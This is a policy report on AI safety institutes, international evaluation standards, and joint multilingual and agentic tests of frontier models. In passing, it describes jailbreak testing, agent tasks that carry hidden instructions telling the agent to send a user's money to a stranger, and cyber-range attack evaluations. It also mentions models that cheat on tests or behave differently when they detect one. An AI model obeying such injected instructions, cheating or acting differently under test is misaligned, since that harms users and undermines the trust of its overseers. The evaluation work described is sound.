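# National AI Safety Institutes, International Standards and Mutual Trust

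## What the institutes do, and what it means to trust their results

Several governments run AI safety institutes, which are technical bodies that test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and advise on its risks. Most of the companies that build these models are American or Chinese, and they offer them worldwide, so many governments may have to judge the same model at the same time. If one country's institute has tested it, other countries have to decide whether to rely on the result or run their own tests.

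On 1 September 2026 the American developer Anthropic launched a model called Mythos 5.1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test it, although American testers had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access at the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Governments outside the United States therefore had to rely on the word of American testers and of Anthropic itself. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and its rival OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business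 Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. By 12 October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a minister's speech covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

### Testers without powers

Britain set the pattern for these bodies. Its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, and by November had turned it into an AI Safety Institute, launched alongside the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) recounts that companies had until then briefed officials on the risks of their own models, and that the companies at Bletchley committed to independent testing. The United States announced an institute in the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding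 the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a single type: a technical government body with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Other governments followed this model more loosely. Singapore, for instance, gave the role to an existing research centre at one of its universities. Ten members, including Kenya and the European Union, now belong to a network of institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

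The institutes' central task is to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In its early evaluations, AISI tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act by itself in ways people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards. The institutes also research topics such as "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. They write guidance, such as the American institute's 2024 draft on how developers should manage the risk of misuse, and exchange methods and findings with one another.

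The mix of work varies a good deal between institutes. Japan's institute announced early on that it would do no research and development of its own. According to Araujo and colleagues, it planned from the beginning to rely on evaluations done by foreign institutes.

Most institutes cannot compel a company to do anything. AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. Myuhng-Joo Kim, the head of Korea's institute, described it "not as a regulator but as a sherpa"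 in *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026). The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which acts as an institute but is also a regulator, with the power to request information from developers and impose sanctions.

Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' lack of powers was useful because it kept them small, expert and out of political fights. Two recent plans would keep enforcement separate from the institutes. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the Commons committee wants a new statutory regulator separate from AISI. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that a new regulator would enforce safety duties on frontier AI companies, while the country's institute supplied the expertise. There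 is no draft law yet, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

### Four kinds of standard

A government can use a foreign test result only if it knows what the testers measured and how. Standards are meant to supply that knowledge. *AI governance and standards* (International Chamber of Commerce, 2025) defines them as documents that specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. Voluntary bodies write them by consensus. The best known of these bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish many AI standards jointly. People who call for "AI standards" may mean any of four rather different documents.

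The most modest kind of standard is a vocabulary standard, which defines terms. ISO/IEC 22989 does this for basic AI concepts. Standards bodies still use different terms for risk, robustness and safety, and ICC considers it unclear whether this will lead to significant differences in practice.

A measurement method tells testers how to run a test and how to score it. The closest example for frontier AI is the guidance that the Network completed in July 2026, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance builds on an earlier document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers the choice of benchmark, the settings used to run the model, the scoring criteria, and "elicitation", which means drawing out the model's best performance. These choices affect the results. A team that gives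 a model better tools and more attempts will usually report a more capable model than a team that asks it once, and a reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell why they differ. The guidance is shared advice among institutes, and no international standards body has adopted it.

Management-process standards concern the organisation. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 must show that it can assess and reduce risks, document its data and communicate clearly with partners and customers, and independent auditors can check that it does. Certification is evidence of how a company works, but it does not measure any particular model. A company could follow every procedure and still misjudge what its newest model can do.

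Last, a performance threshold sets the level at which a further test, a safeguard or a halt is required. The most common thresholds measure the computation used to train a model, which is an input and so only a proxy for performance. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) proposed that institutes agree on compatible performance thresholds and help decide when a risk becomes intolerable. Two years later, performance thresholds are still the least developed of the four kinds. Among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, the Commons committee listed first the lack of risk thresholds and definitions of acceptable harm. It also heard that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

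### From a standard to recognition

In older regulated trades, a standard is the first step in a sequence that ends with one country accepting another's paperwork. Suppose a standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests, presented by a set method. The next step is evaluation, in which a tester runs the method and counts 97 refusals. In conformity assessment, somebody compares the 97 with the required 95, checks that the tester followed the method, and declares that the model meets the standard. In other settings, this assessment may rest on an inspection or an audit. In accreditation, a further body examines the testers' staff, equipment and record-keeping, and formally confirms that they are competent to do such work. The last step is mutual recognition, in which the authorities of two countries agree to accept each other's tests, inspections or certificates in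 place of their own. This makes little sense until the earlier steps are in place.

Each step depends on the one before it. An authority that recognises a foreign certificate gives up its own check, and it is unlikely to do so unless it knows what the issuers certified and who vouches for them.

Frontier AI testing has not got far along this sequence. An institute's evaluation typically ends with a finding, for instance that a model can exploit certain security weaknesses. There is no agreed requirement to judge the finding against, so another country has no pass or fail to recognise. Its government can still read the finding and give it some weight, which is an informal kind of reliance. Some governments want more. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition" of AI security practices (*UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, printed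 by The St Kitts Nevis Observer). Canada's agreement with Korea, signed in July, also supports interoperable standards for evaluating frontier AI. Both agreements are statements of intent and do not oblige either government to accept the other's results.

### Three meanings of trust

"Trust" in a foreign institute can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

One is the testers' competence. Institutes differ widely here, since they must compete with rich companies for engineers, and Variengien and Martinet doubted that every country could afford the skills to evaluate the latest models. Access matters too, because a tester who can only send a model questions learns less than one who can study its inner workings or try a version without its safety training. Without accreditation, institutes earn a reputation for competence through their work. In April 2026, AISI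 showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, whose department includes AISI, said afterwards that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it, as Reuters' *UK Collaborates on Global AI Security Efforts* (2026) reported.

Trust also depends on independence. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues worried that the institutes' closeness to industry, even if productive, might affect their impartiality. This concern is greater where a company is free to withdraw access at any time. An institute may also be too close to its own government. The American request of September 2026 had a security rationale, but it also let the US government decide when foreigners could check American companies' products. Other states have reason to ask whether such a government would publish an awkward result.

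Testers also need discretion, but their duty to keep secrets conflicts with their duty to share warnings. Test results may contain commercial secrets or usable instructions for an attack, and Araujo and colleagues expected companies to resist the free circulation of sensitive data among many countries. The Canadian institute has argued for openness about the purpose and method of an evaluation combined with "selective disclosure", under which evaluators withhold material such as dangerous biological test data and working methods for defeating safeguards. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. That may well protect the secrets, but it does nothing to warn countries outside the partnership.

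An institute can be competent without being independent, and it can be both without sharing its findings promptly. In a hypothetical case, an institute tests a model and reports that it completed 6 of 40 simulated break-ins. Experts in a neighbouring country repeat the test from the published method and get 7, so they have good grounds to think the institute competent. They then learn that the developer had threatened to end the institute's access unless it dropped a group of tests on hospital systems, and that the institute dropped them. The figure of 6 is still right, but it is not much use to the neighbour's health ministry because the developer influenced which tests were left out. Suppose instead that the institute had refused, run the hospital tests, found a serious weakness and told nobody abroad for three months. Its work would have been competent and independent, but the neighbour's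 hospitals would have been just as exposed during that time.

Common standards help most with the first of these problems, because a shared method lets outsiders repeat a test or spot a poor one. Rules on funding, access and publication could make institutes somewhat more independent. But a testing protocol cannot ensure that an institute passes on a warning, since that depends on law and on relations between governments.

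### The case for common standards and the case against

One argument for common standards is that they would reduce duplicated work. Frontier testing needs scarce experts and privileged access. If every country repeats the same tests, developers answer the same questions many times, while smaller countries may never get to ask them. Institutes that shared methods could divide the work by region or subject, as Variengien and Martinet suggested. Their results would also be comparable. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, a commentary from July 2026, says that separately developed methodologies make comparison and collective learning far more difficult. Common standards would also help trade, because a company that can satisfy customers and regulators in many countries by meeting one standard spends less on compliance and reaches more markets. ICC, which represents business, makes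 this argument most strongly, and adds that small firms stand to gain too. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used both the safety and the commercial argument in September 2026 when he called for a "single set of global principles and standards".

President Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". There is a serious argument in the same direction that doesn't depend on his politics. A government that adopts an international threshold lets others help decide what risks its citizens will bear. Even the Commons committee, which favours an international convention, insists that such decisions must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. A second objection is that the science is not ready. In its 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST called for shared testing practices but warned that some protocols, including red-teaming (attempts by testers to make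 a system misbehave), might need further work before they could be standardised. In July 2026 the Network's members were still discussing open questions about how to evaluate AI agents. A premature standard could entrench a weak test and falsely reassure everyone who relied on it. A third objection concerns how standards are made. Consensus takes time, ICC concedes that some participants use the drafting to advance their own policy or trade interests, and a text that everybody can accept may require little more than the most reluctant party already does. These objections are strong against common thresholds, where a mistake or a weak compromise would directly decide which models people may use. They are much weaker against a common vocabulary or common rules for recording how a test was run, because each government remains free to draw its own conclusions from the result.

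## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

The Network is the main place where governments have tried to agree on common methods for testing frontier AI. It grew out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where a group of governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Its members first met in San Francisco that November, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

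### A new name and a British coordinator

The Network took its present name in December 2025, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator for 2026. The ten members stayed the same. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), the Network had refocused on the science behind evaluations, and Britain would lead in turning the members' discussions into detailed guidance.

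British officials presented this as a scientific task that would build trust. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, said in a press release from DSIT, Britain's technology department, that the aim was to help partners develop rigorous and practical tests. There is a good case for a narrower task of this kind, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to count a model's successes and failures, and any judgement about safety needs those counts. The Network's joint tests, all held under the old name, already had this purpose. Their organisers wanted to improve methods and treated the scores as secondary.

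The change could also reasonably be called a retreat from safety. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes earlier in 2025. The Network now publicly gives trust and adoption as its main reasons for testing, and its July 2026 guidance leaves out tests of safeguards. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, counted only three published joint exercises by November 2026, and all three predate the new name.

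The name alone is weak evidence either way, since the Network never helped decide which models were safe enough to release. Its next guidance will be better evidence. Members plan to write about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, and AISI has said that they will pay particular attention to agents' capabilities. It would suggest a retreat if the guidance covered only how well agents perform, and not whether they do harm when someone asks them to or tricks them into it.

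### Three joint tests

Before the San Francisco meeting, the US AI Safety Institute, AISI and Singapore's institute ran a small pilot. They tested an open (freely downloadable) Llama model from the American company Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) calls the pilot a "proof-of-concept" that would begin to clarify how institutes should test together.

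The next exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English, the language in which developers mostly train and test them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The test set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to get a model to break its rules. One prompt asked how to discreetly find someone's home address from their IP address. Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts across nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

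A third AI model, called a judge model, graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the institutes graded the same answers, and their grade counted when the two disagreed. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japan's own tests, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But on privacy, one model did about 14 points worse in English than in its best language.

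The institutes moved on to testing agents later in 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A few were ambiguous, such as a request to send information to someone who shared a name with another person. The tools were simulated. Of the two models tested, the larger passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller about 23%.

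These scores are hard to read as measures of safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. Canada's testers noticed that the smaller model seemed harder to attack in Farsi than in English when the user's own request was innocent. They concluded that this was because the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and they expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

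AISI led the other strand, on cybersecurity. Together with the EU AI Office and Australia, it gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench. The models attempted each puzzle ten times, and the testers then changed one setting at a time to measure its effect. With an ordinary prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and Model F in 56.5%. On Cybench, which is much harder, their success rates were 10.5% and 8.2%.

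The full reports on the language and agent exercises do not list a US institute among the participants. But the testers used a version of Cybench built by the US centre, by then called CAISI.

The members who took part also did different work. Adan and colleagues reviewed every institute's documented role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff graded answers in the language exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks and the accompanying tools for the agent exercise, but there is no record of them running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. Singapore produced the main set of answers in both rounds of language testing, and the other institutes mostly graded them. The exercises are therefore good evidence of how graders differ, but weaker evidence of whether two institutes working separately from the start would reach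 the same result.

### How two competent institutes can disagree

The clearest example comes from Japan. In the language exercise, the two models answered the same 400 Japanese prompts, and both the judge model and human annotators graded the answers. Vij and colleagues report the counts used to calculate the percentages.

| Grader | Model 1: acceptable answers | Model 2: acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
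| Judge model | 359 of 400 (89.8%) | 389 of 400 (97.3%) |
| Human annotators | 319 of 400 (79.8%) | 370 of 400 (92.5%) |

If a regulator required 85% of answers to be acceptable, an institute that relied on the judge model would pass Model 1 and one that relied on human annotators would fail it, even though both used the same prompts and looked at the same answers. The refusal counts differed even more. The judge model found 67 refusals in Model 1's answers, and the annotators found 152.

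Such disagreements usually arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The tested model explained what kind of hair sample works and recommended getting legal advice. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator thought its detail and tone encouraged the user to go ahead.

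On Model 1's answers, the judge model erred only by being too lenient. Human annotators agreed with all 41 of its rejections and rejected 40 more answers that it had accepted. An institute could therefore trust its rejections and have people check only the answers it accepted. This pattern may not hold in other tests. In the agent exercise, one judge model's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

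People disagree as well. French and English annotators read similar answers about disabling copyright controls, and only the French annotator thought them detailed enough to act on. When a model repeated a password by accident, the Chinese annotator counted a successful attack and the English one did not. The right answer can also depend on local law. On prompts testing whether a model would help to copy protected works, the Cantonese annotator, who worked in Canada, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright there since 2016. Even within the report on the agent exercise, Canada gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1% and France gives it as 60%. The two may have used different rules for answers that nobody could assess.

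The number of attempts can matter more than the grader. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. An institute that counted a puzzle as solved after one success would therefore report a score 57 percentage points higher than one that required success on all ten. Either rule can be sensible, because a criminal needs to break into a system only once, while a company needs an agent that defends its network to work every day.

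Other settings had less effect than the testers expected. Extra instructions to reason step by step lowered Model E's score on Intercode from 67.5% to about 62%, but the overall statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt or from removing a single tool. When testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the models usually found another way to run them, but they used far more tokens (short pieces of text). Model F used about 120 times as many on Intercode as it had before. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no additional successes, though Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might make better use of the higher limit.

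Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F was largely unaffected. Korea tried eleven temperatures on a different model in the fraud and leakage tests and saw no significant difference. This variation between models makes it harder to write a standard, because fixing one temperature for all models would make testing uniform but could put Model E at a disadvantage. Seah and colleagues suggest that testers look for the best settings for each model before the full test, which is fairer to the models but gives institutes more room to differ.

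The tests also contained plain mistakes. The instructions for one puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the testing environment in 40% of Model F's failures on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. An institute that found and repaired these faults would probably rate the same model as more capable than one that did not.

### What the members agree on

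In February 2026, after discussions in San Diego, the members set out eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check their results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts, and describe each evaluation separately. They should state how uncertain the results are, write headline findings that policymakers can understand, and consider different languages and cultures. The points are sensible but so general that both sides in the Japanese example could claim to follow them.

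The five questions that the members left open are closer to what governments would need to settle before relying on one another. The members did not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators should do first when money is short, what they should keep secret, how much freedom a report template should allow, and how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and controls, and not just the model.

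By July, three members had published answers to some of these questions. France recommended working out which decision the results will inform, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute discussed how to build realistic test environments for whole systems and how to combine automated grading with human grading. Canada argued for selective disclosure. AISI listed no answers on risk models or report templates. Templates matter because a government that receives reports in ten different forms will struggle to compare them.

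*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is much more specific. It is for outside evaluators, including private ones, who use existing benchmarks with automatic grading. It advises them to define exactly what they want to measure, then find a benchmark that measures it. They should also check that the benchmark is hard enough that strong models don't all score near the top, and that the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

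Next they divide the questions into three sets for elicitation. They experiment by hand on two to five questions, use 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The separation matters because a prompt tuned on certain questions tends to do better on those than on new ones.

Evaluators should also keep detailed records, including the model version, the company that served it, the state of its safeguards, the temperature, the prompts, the number of trials, the scoring rules and the code version. They should save the complete logs of both the tested model and any judge model, and have people check a representative sample of the judge's grades. The Network warns them to watch for models that cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, and for signs that a model behaves differently because it has detected a test.

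The document does not cover red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, tests that need expert graders, or studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. It refers readers elsewhere for most issues specific to agents, and it does not explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret a result. Many of the tests that governments care about most, such as whether a model would help someone make a weapon or whether its safeguards would prevent this, are therefore wholly or partly outside the document's scope.

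This document alone would not let a second institute repeat a test, because it tells evaluators to record their choices but leaves most of those choices to them. Suppose two institutes test a model's knowledge of chemistry with a benchmark of 40 questions. If each keeps 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score, that leaves 8 to 12, and a single question moves the result by about 8 to 12.5 percentage points. The institutes may well keep different questions, and they are likely to choose different prompts and judge models. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and an institute with so few questions would do better to find more. Even so, two institutes that both followed the guidance could easily get scores ten points apart.

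If the first institute also handed over its records, code and logs, the second would have a much better chance of repeating the test, particularly with an open model that it could run on its own computers. Closed models are more difficult because their output can vary even at a temperature of zero, and two companies may serve the same model with noticeably different abilities. If the test questions are dangerous, the first institute may refuse to share them, and then the second cannot repeat the test without a confidential agreement.

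### Whether members could accept one another's results

Neither the February consensus nor the July guidance commits any member to accept another's evaluations, although the idea dates from the Network's early days. When the American company Scale AI became a testing partner of the US AI Safety Institute, it said in *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* that developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. Scale had a commercial interest in this because it would run the tests.

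The agent exercise gives some sense of how much work institutes could save by sharing. Ten attempts at each of 119 puzzles come to 1,190 runs for one model at one group of settings. If all ten members did this separately, they would need 11,900 runs and ten teams to read transcripts and repair faulty puzzles, and they would mostly get the same results. Small institutes would gain most from sharing, as would Japan's, which plans to rely on foreign evaluations.

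But the savings would be smaller for tests that depend on local conditions. A hacking puzzle works much the same way in Nairobi and Ottawa, but a test of whether a model helps with fraud has to reflect the payment services and languages that local criminals use. When Singapore's testers translated Kenya's fraud tasks into Hindi, they had to replace Kenyan mobile payments with an Indian equivalent. A country that accepted foreign results would still need people who could adapt tests in this way.

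The greater danger is that the partner stops sharing. The White House's request to withhold models from Britain showed how quickly one government can interrupt another's testing. A country that had closed its own testing team to save money would be in a much worse position than Britain was, because it would have to hire scarce engineers, find computing power and negotiate access with developers while companies kept releasing models.

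Adan and colleagues count resources as an evaluator's own only if the provider cannot withdraw them at will. A partner's test results would not qualify unless an agreement required the partner to keep supplying them. A country with no testing team is still better off with such results than with none. But because the results may stop coming, a country that has a team has a strong reason to keep it, even if the team only repeats a sample of its partners' tests. Members could also agree to give notice before withdrawing, and to let partners keep the logs and code they had already received.

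Several other steps are missing. The institutes would need an exact protocol for each test, with fixed rules for attempts and grading, and would then have to run it separately on the same model and publish the results side by side. This would show how much scores from competent institutes normally differ. If they typically varied by six points, a government would know not to read much into a three-point gap between two models, or to set a pass mark as though the measurement were exact. The cybersecurity strand of the agent exercise came closest to this, but the three institutes that ran the models first matched their set-ups and then divided the settings among themselves.

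Any accreditation would also have to cover the outside experts some institutes rely on. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations for the agent exercise, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*.

Members could make this easier by accepting each other's measurements without accepting the conclusions other governments draw from them. Canada might trust a British finding that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking puzzles and still decide for itself how much hacking ability is too much. Members would not have to agree on a threshold, though developers would not get the single approval they would presumably prefer.

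Tiers of membership would allow some institutes to begin before all ten were ready. Institutes that had run models themselves and done well in a side-by-side comparison could form an inner tier, whose members would accept one another's measurements. An outer tier would contribute tasks, translations and graders, and receive the results. The tiers could also vary by subject, so Kenya might lead on fraud in Kiswahili and rely on Britain for cybersecurity.

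The risk is that institutes in the outer tier stay there permanently. Adan and colleagues argue that an institute can take part in evaluations without having authority over them, and that access has to come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. On their evidence, Kenya moved from grading answers to designing tasks but never got to run a model. If the Network required institutes to have run models before joining the inner tier, it would have to give those in the outer tier the computing power and access to do so, and the richer members would probably have to pay.

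## The British and American institutes: what makes a national body credible

The British and American institutes started in the same month of 2023 with similar designs. Three years later, both still tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. But in the spring of 2026 other governments were asking the British institute to share what it knew, while the American one stopped publishing its evaluations in June and had no permanent director by the autumn. Neither institute has legal powers over developers, so such powers can't explain the difference.

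### Money and people

Both institutes are part of ordinary ministries. AISI belongs to Britain's technology department, and the American centre belongs to NIST, part of the Commerce Department. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Transformer's July 2026 comparison of the two bodies, says that no law sets out the American centre's duties and that nobody in the federal government or the companies has to act on its findings.

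The American centre is much smaller than AISI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer put the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much. Together, the comparisons imply that AISI's budget is $80 million to $90 million a year. The American figures differ because Transformer added half of a $10 million government technology loan, spread over two years, to the $10 million that Congress appropriated. The centre's regular budget is therefore about an eighth of AISI's, but in 2026 it could spend between a fifth and a sixth of what AISI had. AISI also had more than three times as many staff.

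The gap is likely to grow. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that Britain's October Budget included an additional £120 million for AISI. That is more than AISI's annual budget on either estimate, but the yearly increase depends on how long the money has to last. Over four years, it would be £30 million a year. A bill in the US House of Representatives would raise the American centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law.

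The American centre has a small budget but some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, by Transformer's account, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Its leadership has been less steady. In April 2026 the White House removed a new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department did not explain why, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since. Britain's AISI also changed directors, with Henry de Zoete replacing Adam Beaumont, the interim director.

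### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) noted. These voluntary arrangements worked well in April 2026 but failed with Mythos 5.1 in September.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it was too powerful for general release. This was both a warning and praise for the company's own product, so governments had good reason to want a second opinion. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments disagreed about much but thought they needed independent verification. Anthropic gave AISI early access, and AISI could compare the new model with older ones because it had been running tests of hacking skill since 2023.

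The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, ten times the highest limit in the Network's agent exercise.

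The other kind was a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model has to attack in many steps. AISI built a range called The Last Ones, with 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and estimated that people would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with more.

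The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

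The published account gives the number of attempts, the token limits and the scores of earlier models, and refers readers to a paper that describes the range. This is enough for an expert elsewhere to find weaknesses. The comparison over several years covers only the easier puzzles, because AISI's chart for the harder ones starts with models from August 2025. The number of attempts is also small. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a newer version of the model in May, it completed The Last Ones 6 times in 10 and Cooling Tower 3 times in 10. With ten attempts each time, the rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck.

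AISI has also corrected itself in public. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and in May it said that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. When an institute publishes estimates and then revises them, outsiders get a record of its mistakes, which helps them decide how far to trust its next estimate.

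Other governments understandably wanted AISI's help after April. They could not simply buy access to the model, whereas AISI had used it and could say fairly exactly what the model had and had not done. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible for AISI, said that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but she had an interest in describing foreign demand as strong. The developers' own documents are better evidence of the institute's competence. Transformer found that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none from the American centre. This evidence is still incomplete, because developers choose what to credit and the American centre may have reported findings that nobody could publish.

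### The American centre's retreat from view

The centre has had three names in three years. It was the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), around the time Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

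Its access to models grew over the same period. The institute made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. On paper, this access is at least as good as AISI's. Classified testing is especially useful for questions about weapons, where a tester may need secret information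 to judge whether a model's answer is right.

The public part of this work soon stopped. White House officials told CAISI to take the May announcement down, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. In June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order. CAISI kept testing for the government's use. Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI was still not publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August.

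The executive order of 2 June moved some of the authority elsewhere. It asks developers to let the government test advanced models up to 30 days before they give other partners access. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified set of tests to decide which models the order covers. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing work, so the order did not abolish CAISI's role. But some officials complained that the order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

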